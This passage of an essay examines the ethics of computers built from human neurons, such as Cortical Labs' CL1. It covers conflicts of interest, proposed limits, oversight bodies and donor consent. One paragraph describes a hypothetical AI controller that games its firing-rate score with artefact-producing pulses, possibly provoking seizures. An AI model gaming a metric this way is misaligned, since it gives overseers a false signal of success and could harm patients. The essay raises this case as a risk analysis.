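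Neither paper contains such a commitment. According to the 2024 paper, cultures with "hallmarks" of morally relevant states would receive stricter consideration, but it doesn't specify what that might lead to. In the interview with New Atlas, Kagan favoured a tiered approach and thought consciousness very unlikely, but said that experiments on conscious cultures could still be worthwhile if they led, for example, to a cure for dementia. He pointed out that people already experiment on animals with some level of consciousness.

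Anyone who accepts animal research will find this position hard to reject outright. But scientists who experiment on animals usually need approval from a committee that weighs the harm against the benefit. The dementia example also assumes a great benefit, and much of what people do with a CL1 will have no such aim. Kagan said people had asked whether the cells could play music or mine Bitcoin, and that the company wanted to make the technology available even for ideas it found "a bit out there".

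He also said that "no one can regulate this yet because we don't understand it well enough". China has since taken steps towards regulation. In April 2025, its national ethics committee issued guidelines that, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, call for several methods of monitoring neural organoids for signs of consciousness. The guidelines set no numerical thresholds, which supports part of Kagan's point. Still, an authority can require monitoring before it knows exactly what thresholds to set.

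Kagan has a financial interest in the answer, so it matters more who decides. In the 2022 commentary, he and Daniela Duc disclosed that they worked for Cortical Labs and declared no other competing interests. In 2023 he declared shares in the company and patents on related technology, and in 2024 he and Alon Loeffler, another employee, both declared an interest in patents. He didn't state when he acquired these interests, so each declaration may have been complete when he made it. His other co-authors on these papers work at universities and research institutes.

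Cortical Labs could lose its main product if evidence showed that cultures suffer, and its scientists would be well placed to find that evidence or overlook it. As one of the company's senior executives, Kagan would probably also have a say in whether sales continued. This conflict of interest doesn't make his arguments wrong. The 2023 paper leaves the ethical boundaries to "meaningful dialogue" with the public and stakeholders, but gives nobody the power to settle a disagreement. It would help if the company published in advance which results would lead it to pause an experiment, and gave the recordings to scientists with no stake in the outcome.

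### The case for firmer limits

In *Cerebral Organoids and Biological Hybrids as New Entities in the Moral Landscape* (2022), which appeared alongside Kagan's commentary, Alice Andrea Chinaia and Andrea Lavazza argue that a sentient or conscious human organoid would be a new kind of living being with its own moral status. Any hybrid containing it would have at least the same status if the organoid kept its key features. This is plausible, since a brain implant doesn't lower a person's moral status. If they are right, a company could not escape its duties to conscious tissue by calling the tissue a component. But their claim is conditional and gives no reason to think that any existing culture is conscious.

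They also see less justification for connecting organoids to machines than for grafting them into animals, since grafting may help scientists solve problems with blood supply and transplantation. Kagan has an answer for at least some cases. He told New Atlas that drugs could affect neurons playing a game very differently from idle ones, so a closed loop may make drug tests more informative.

Milford and colleagues want researchers to avoid creating anything that may be capable of morally relevant experience. They do not call for a moratorium on all related research, but they want work like DishBrain "strictly curtailed", with limits on the number and types of neurons, the uses of the cultures and the length of experiments. These limits would stay in place until there was some consensus on what consciousness involves, how to measure it and how much suffering to accept. A laboratory could follow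 such limits today, because counting neurons and timing experiments do not require a theory of consciousness. But Milford and colleagues give no figures. The consensus may also never come, and limits strict enough to rule out every risk could block the experiments most likely to produce it.

Other advocates of early limits are more worried about the market than the laboratory. They fear a repeat of factory farming, in which companies that refuse to exploit possibly conscious tissue lose out to competitors that do exploit it. One proposal is a moratorium on the widespread sale of machines like the CL1. The aim is to act before an industry has investors and customers who will fight restrictions, so the proposal doesn't depend on the CL1 being conscious. But a drug researcher and a hobbyist may want the same machine, so rules about what buyers may do with it would do less damage to medicine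 than a ban on selling it.

Birch's approach is more flexible. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), which discusses DishBrain, he calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence that it may be able to feel is serious enough to warrant precautions. Those precautions should be proportionate, so they could be as light as an extra ethical review. Kagan and colleagues' complaints about prohibition have little force against a precaution that light. They could still deny that today's cultures are candidates, but they would have to argue that the chance of feeling is too small to act on, which is harder than pointing out that nobody has proved the cultures can feel.

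### Is consciousness a distraction?

Some critics, including Frederic Gilbert, who co-wrote the 2022 commentary, think everyone above is spending too much time on the wrong problem. Harris, McGivern and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural organoids and AI*, argue that vivid speculation about conscious organoids draws attention and regulatory effort away from risks that already exist. They classify each risk by the evidence for it. Contaminated cell lines, biased datasets and privacy disputes are "observed", meaning they have already occurred in related fields. Artificial consciousness is only "possible", which they define as having no evidence for or against it.

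In one of their examples, an AI program controls the stimulation of an organoid to make its neurons fire more often. Each electrical pulse leaves a trace in the recording that looks like a large burst of firing. The program could therefore score well by sending repeated pulses without improving the tissue, and might even provoke seizures. If doctors relied on systems like this to choose treatments, patients could be harmed whether or not the organoid felt anything.

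Harris and colleagues also point to tissue that surgeons remove from human and animal brains. People generally regard this tissue as unconscious, though it can be larger and more mature than an organoid and may once have helped to store memories. The comparison is a good challenge to anyone who worries only about organoids, but it is weaker as evidence that organoids lack experiences, because nobody can reliably test the removed tissue for experiences either.

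They rank risks by how well documented they are and leave out how bad they would be. A small chance of creating suffering in millions of cultures could matter more than a well-documented risk of wasted experiments. They also don't show how much attention consciousness has taken from other problems. In practice, though, they accept some precaution, including guardrails and early warning signs, and say that concerns about consciousness would become actionable if several indicators agreed.

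### Oversight from outside

Like Kagan, the Asilomar participants and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics warn against acting too early. The Council thinks that new legislation on organoids would be premature and prefers guidance on best practice, which Kagan and colleagues had recommended in 2022. The summary of the Council's report, which has the same title, *Neural organoids* (2026), lists nine recommendations, including a log of every project.

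| | Kagan and colleagues | Asilomar Conference | Nuffield Council on Bioethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main approach | Best-practice guidelines and anticipatory governance | International guidance, with regulation if guidance fails | National guidance, with regular review of the need for a law |
| Reason for closer review | Unspecified "hallmarks" of morally relevant states | Combinations of size, complexity and function, still to be chosen | Signs of possible sentience, still to be chosen |
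| Who sets the standards | Researchers, in dialogue with the public and stakeholders | A body that includes scientists, ethicists, patients and others | An alliance of regulators, funders, tissue banks and journals |
| Keeping track of research | No register proposed | Continuous monitoring of the field | A log of every project, academic or commercial |

The outside bodies differ from Kagan mainly in giving people other than the researchers a routine role in spotting problems. The international guidelines for stem cell research ask laboratories only to report work on organoids in a dish, however complex the tissue is. One working group at Asilomar complained that nobody knows how much of this research is being done. The conference participants therefore proposed thresholds that would trigger a mandatory review, and suggested that journals and funders could require compliance. They would act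 while the risk is still theoretical, whereas Kagan and colleagues expect the measures to emerge from the research.

Neither body says what finding should end an experiment. The Council states that signs of possible sentience should prompt deeper scrutiny but do not mean the research should stop. It would ask the public whether there are any "red lines", which at least opens the question to people outside the field.

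The Council's recommendations are hardest to apply to commercial work. The Council notes that private companies may have no established ethics review, and that customers who rent organoids over the internet from the Swiss company FinalSpark need not disclose what they do with them. Among the features that might make sentience more likely, it lists a computer connection that lets tissue interact with its surroundings, which the CL1 provides. But the recommendations apply only to Britain, and Cortical Labs is in Melbourne. They also concern organoids and similar models, whereas the CL1's neurons grow on a grid of electrodes, so even a British university that bought one might not have to log its experiments. Kagan's own objection to dividing cultures into monolayers and organoids is a good reason to extend the recommendations to the CL1.

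## What cell donors should be told

The human neurons in these machines are usually grown from a small sample of a donor's blood or skin. Savulescu, Gyngell and Sawai, who later wrote with Kagan, asked in *Tech firms are making computer chips with human cells* (May 2022) whether people who donate tissue for research realise that it may end up in a computer, and whether their consent is valid if they don't.

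In The Conversation, Savulescu and colleagues imagined a 2030 phone with a processor made of neurons and asked whether the cell donor should get some of the profit. The obvious precedent was Henrietta Lacks, an African-American woman whose cells researchers and drug companies used for decades without her knowledge. The article also included a statement from Kagan, who called fully informed consent "of paramount importance" and said donors should have the chance to agree on compensation.

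### The 2023 paper's answer

When Kagan and colleagues returned to consent the following year, they expected it to be "particularly challenging" for SBI because the systems may come to do complex things. Donors should understand what SBI specifically involves, have time to reflect on the risks and benefits, and be able to negotiate fair compensation. Researchers would also need to protect donors' privacy, settle who owns and profits from the results, and manage samples they store long-term.

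Kagan and colleagues added that these duties "should not be a barrier to research", especially in the early stages. Giving skin, saliva or a little blood carries minimal risk, and a few donors can supply many systems. They then set donor issues aside to discuss how people will use SBI and whether it could become conscious, questions they thought had received less attention.

The remark about barriers may only mean that researchers can easily find enough well-informed volunteers, which is probably true. If it means that early research can go ahead with poorly informed donors, the reasons given don't support it. A donor may object to what happens to the cells afterwards, even if donating them carries little physical risk. And a company that needs fewer donors can more easily explain the plan to each of them.

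The claim that few donors are needed also fits some uses better than others. A company that only wants neurons for computing could manage with one donor, but the drug testing that Kagan and colleagues propose would take many. Elsewhere in the paper, they point out that most existing stem cell lines come from people of European ancestry, although responses to drugs can vary with genetic background. They therefore want drug tests to use lines from people of many ancestries, and eventually from the patients themselves.

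### Neurons for sale and for rent

Cortical Labs launched the CL1 in March 2025 at a price of $35,000, according to Cuthbertson's *'Body in a box'* (2025). The company's founder, Hon Weng Chong, says in Frazis's *Living computers* (2026) that the buyers are typically research laboratories that can already grow and maintain cells. Everyone else can run code on the company's neurons over the internet. The web page for this service, *Cortical Cloud*, advertises "neural compute on demand" and mentions industries "from customer service to security protocols".

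In March 2026 the company announced two small data centres, one in Melbourne and one in Singapore, according to Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026). Stan's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (2026) reports that the Singapore rack, with 20 units, was running by August. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) puts the number of units in Melbourne at 120. Chong says a culture usually has about 200,000 neurons, though the company can grow 800,000 on a chip. At the lower figure, the two sites would hold about 28 million neurons when full, all of which could in principle come from one donor.

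Cortical Labs doesn't choose what its customers do with the neurons. Chong told Frazis that the company did not run the Doom experiment itself. Sean Cole, a computer science student at the University of Sussex, built it with the company's tools. Another early user let the neurons influence which words a language model picked, and someone else connected them to a trading system, though the results were "not necessarily profitable".

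Some donors might care more about who funds the work. In April 2023, Cortical Labs raised US$10 million from investors including In-Q-Tel, the venture capital arm of the CIA. That investment doesn't show that any culture has done military work, but the possibility isn't far-fetched. Savulescu and colleagues reported that Koniku, another company building devices from neurons, expected its technology to transform several industries, including the military and airport security. A pacifist who gave blood to help people with dementia would want to know about either company's plans before it received her cells.

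### One blood sample, five kinds of consent

Suppose that a woman gives blood in 2018 for a study of epilepsy. The laboratory makes stem cells from the blood and stores the resulting cell line. In 2026 a company acquires the line, grows neurons from it and rents them out by the hour. Whether she has any say depends on what she signed. *Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research* (2025) discusses the main models, and this is roughly how each would apply to her:

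| Kind of consent | What she agrees to in 2018 | What happens in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Project-specific | The epilepsy study | The company needs her permission and can't use the line without it |
| Broad | A wide range of future research, which others will choose | The laboratory can release the line without asking, if the rental counts as research |
| Broad, with an explanation | The same, after reading that her cells might become brain tissue | The laboratory can still release the line, but she knew about the brain tissue |
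| Dynamic | An initial set of uses, with choices she can change online | She can see the proposed use and refuse it |
| Consent for governance | Rules on privacy, ethical oversight and sharing benefits | Whoever enforces the rules checks the rental against them |

Broad consent is common because tissue banks hold samples from very large numbers of people for many years, and contacting everyone about every study would be slow and expensive. Broad consent works best when the later studies resemble the ones donors had in mind. A customer who rents neurons and uses them to trade shares isn't obviously doing research, so the woman's consent might not cover the rental even if we think she knew enough when she signed.

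Telling donors more helps only with uses that someone has already thought of. Cortical Labs was founded in 2019, a year after her donation, so even the most conscientious laboratory is unlikely to have mentioned renting neurons by the hour. Harvard Magazine points out that some stem cell lines now in use are older than brain organoids.

Dynamic consent lets a donor decide later, provided that somebody can still reach her, which is harder if she is anonymous. FinalSpark, a Swiss company that rents out organoids, buys stem cells from a clinic in Japan, and the donors are anonymous, according to a news report quoted on Slashdot. A tissue bank could keep the donors' names and pass on messages without telling the company who they were. If a donor withdrew after a year, the bank could stop further use of her cells but couldn't undo what customers had already done with them.

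Consent for governance would protect a donor from uses that the rules exclude, such as work for an army, but it would not satisfy a donor who wants to judge each project herself. Project-specific consent would satisfy her, which is why *Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research* favours it for now, although it makes more work for researchers.

Even project-specific consent is hard to apply to a rental service, because there is no single project to describe. If the woman agrees to let anyone rent her neurons for any lawful purpose, she has given something very close to broad consent. A sensible arrangement would probably combine two of the models. The company would ask specifically whether it may use her cells in computers, and promise to follow published rules about who can rent them and for what.

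### What potential donors say

The same paper reports an online survey from December 2022, which Sawai helped to run. It had 326 valid responses from people in Japan, 91 per cent of whom had never heard of brain organoids. Respondents read a short introduction to the research and were then told that some institutions let researchers decide how to use donated cells, so that "brain organoids could be produced from your donated cells". When asked whether they would donate to such an institution, 48 people (15 per cent) said yes, 116 (36 per cent) said no, 121 (37 per cent) said it depended and 41 didn't know.

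The reasons matter more than the totals for Kagan's argument. Of the people who refused, 74 explained why. The most common reason, which 34 gave, was wanting to know what the research was and what it was for. Another 22 were uncomfortable about not knowing how researchers would use their cells, and 19 didn't want to leave the decision to researchers. Kagan and colleagues rely on the low risk of giving blood, but only four people mentioned risks to themselves.

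The survey cannot show how many of the 36 per cent refused because of organoids, since it had no comparison group that answered the question without hearing about them. Some may dislike broad consent for any purpose. In another recent Japanese survey, which the paper cites, only 23.9 per cent of people preferred broad consent for tissue banks in general. The organoid survey also overrepresented graduates and people in their forties, and none of its respondents was deciding about a real donation.

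Other studies have found much more support. MacDuffie and colleagues interviewed 67 people, mostly in the United States, who had given cells for organoid research or were guardians of someone who had. They were probably more sympathetic to it than the public. All of them accepted broad consent, but only for research with a medical purpose, which a share-trading program wouldn't have.

The Japanese survey suggests that people's willingness to donate cells depends on the purpose. Between 61 and 70 per cent of respondents would give cells for each of the listed medical purposes, such as developing treatments, but only 42 per cent would do so for basic research on the brain. The survey didn't cover computers. It would be surprising if renting neurons to strangers had more support than basic research, but researchers should ask people about it.

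Some objections may rest on mistakes, such as the idea that an organoid could inherit the donor's memories or personality. According to the survey, scientists should correct these beliefs but respect the refusal of anyone who still objects. That seems right, because a tissue bank can leave a donor's cells out of a project without agreeing with her reasons, and so few donors are needed that a refusal would hinder the research very little.

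### Do today's donors know?

*Researchers are building computers that run on brain organoids*, published in *Nature* on 27 July 2026, accuses the field of neglecting a major ethical issue and warns that people who give tissue for biomedical research "might have no idea" that scientists are using their cells in biocomputers. The next day, Vladimir Gubailovsky described in the Russian magazine TechInsider how this can happen. Most donors hope to help find treatments for diseases such as cancer, but standard forms often include an open-ended clause about keeping samples for future research. Many donors therefore probably don't know about this use of their cells, though we can't tell from this how many.

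Scientists and ethicists had already argued about broad consent at the Asilomar meeting in November 2025, as The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics* reports. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor and one of the organisers, thinks it isn't enough here: "With particularly controversial areas, you need something more than just a blanket consent," he says in Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*.

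The Nuffield Council on Bioethics takes a milder view in its May 2026 report. It would let donors keep giving broad consent but wants that consent to be "sufficiently informed", partly because studies abroad suggest that the public may be especially concerned about neural organoids. It also notes that Britain's Human Tissue Act 2004 does not cover neural organoids. In October 2026 the Council announced, in *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed*, that it would lead the alliance it had recommended. The alliance's guidance will probably cover informed consent and may soon clarify how much information is sufficient.

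Cortical Labs seems to inform its donors better than some of its competitors do. In *The disembodied brain cells playing video games*, Barnes (2026) reports that the company grows neurons from the blood of "eager" donors who, according to Kagan, include its founder. A founder is about as well informed as a donor can be. Barnes adds that some other companies buy material from people who probably don't know how it is used or that anyone is making money from it.

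In the Sydney Opera House interview *Why your next computer may be a lab-grown brain*, Kagan described the source of the cells as one of the easier ethical questions, since a single blood donation from any consenting adult is enough. That makes donors easy to find, but neither the interview nor Barnes's article explains what the company tells its donors about customers, whether they can withdraw, or whether they receive any of the revenue.

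The cells may also come from donors other than the company's own. According to Nexithon Technologies, the National University of Singapore's medical school grows the cells for the Singapore rack. A laboratory that buys a CL1 may already have its own stem cell lines, including some from people who gave broad consent years ago. Cortical Labs could sell machines only to laboratories that agree to use cells from donors who have accepted this kind of use. That would be a small burden for ordinary computing, because a laboratory can make a new line from a new volunteer. It would be harder on a team studying a rare disease, which may not be able to replace the line it has.

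Consent forms can be detailed without becoming unworkable. California's rules on stem cell research, which UC Irvine has turned into a checklist, already require researchers to tell donors that laboratories may keep the cells for many years, and whether people working with the cells will be able to identify the donor. A form for neural computing could also say that customers may rent the neurons, whether those customers could include armies or intelligence agencies, and that nobody can list every use in advance. It should also explain the terms of payment and what happens if the donor changes their mind.

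An honest consent form would say that scientists can't yet test whether a culture feels anything, even if most doubt it. Some people would decline to donate for that reason, and they should be free to. But if a culture could suffer, a donor's consent wouldn't make hurting it acceptable, any more than a breeder's permission makes it acceptable to hurt a dog.
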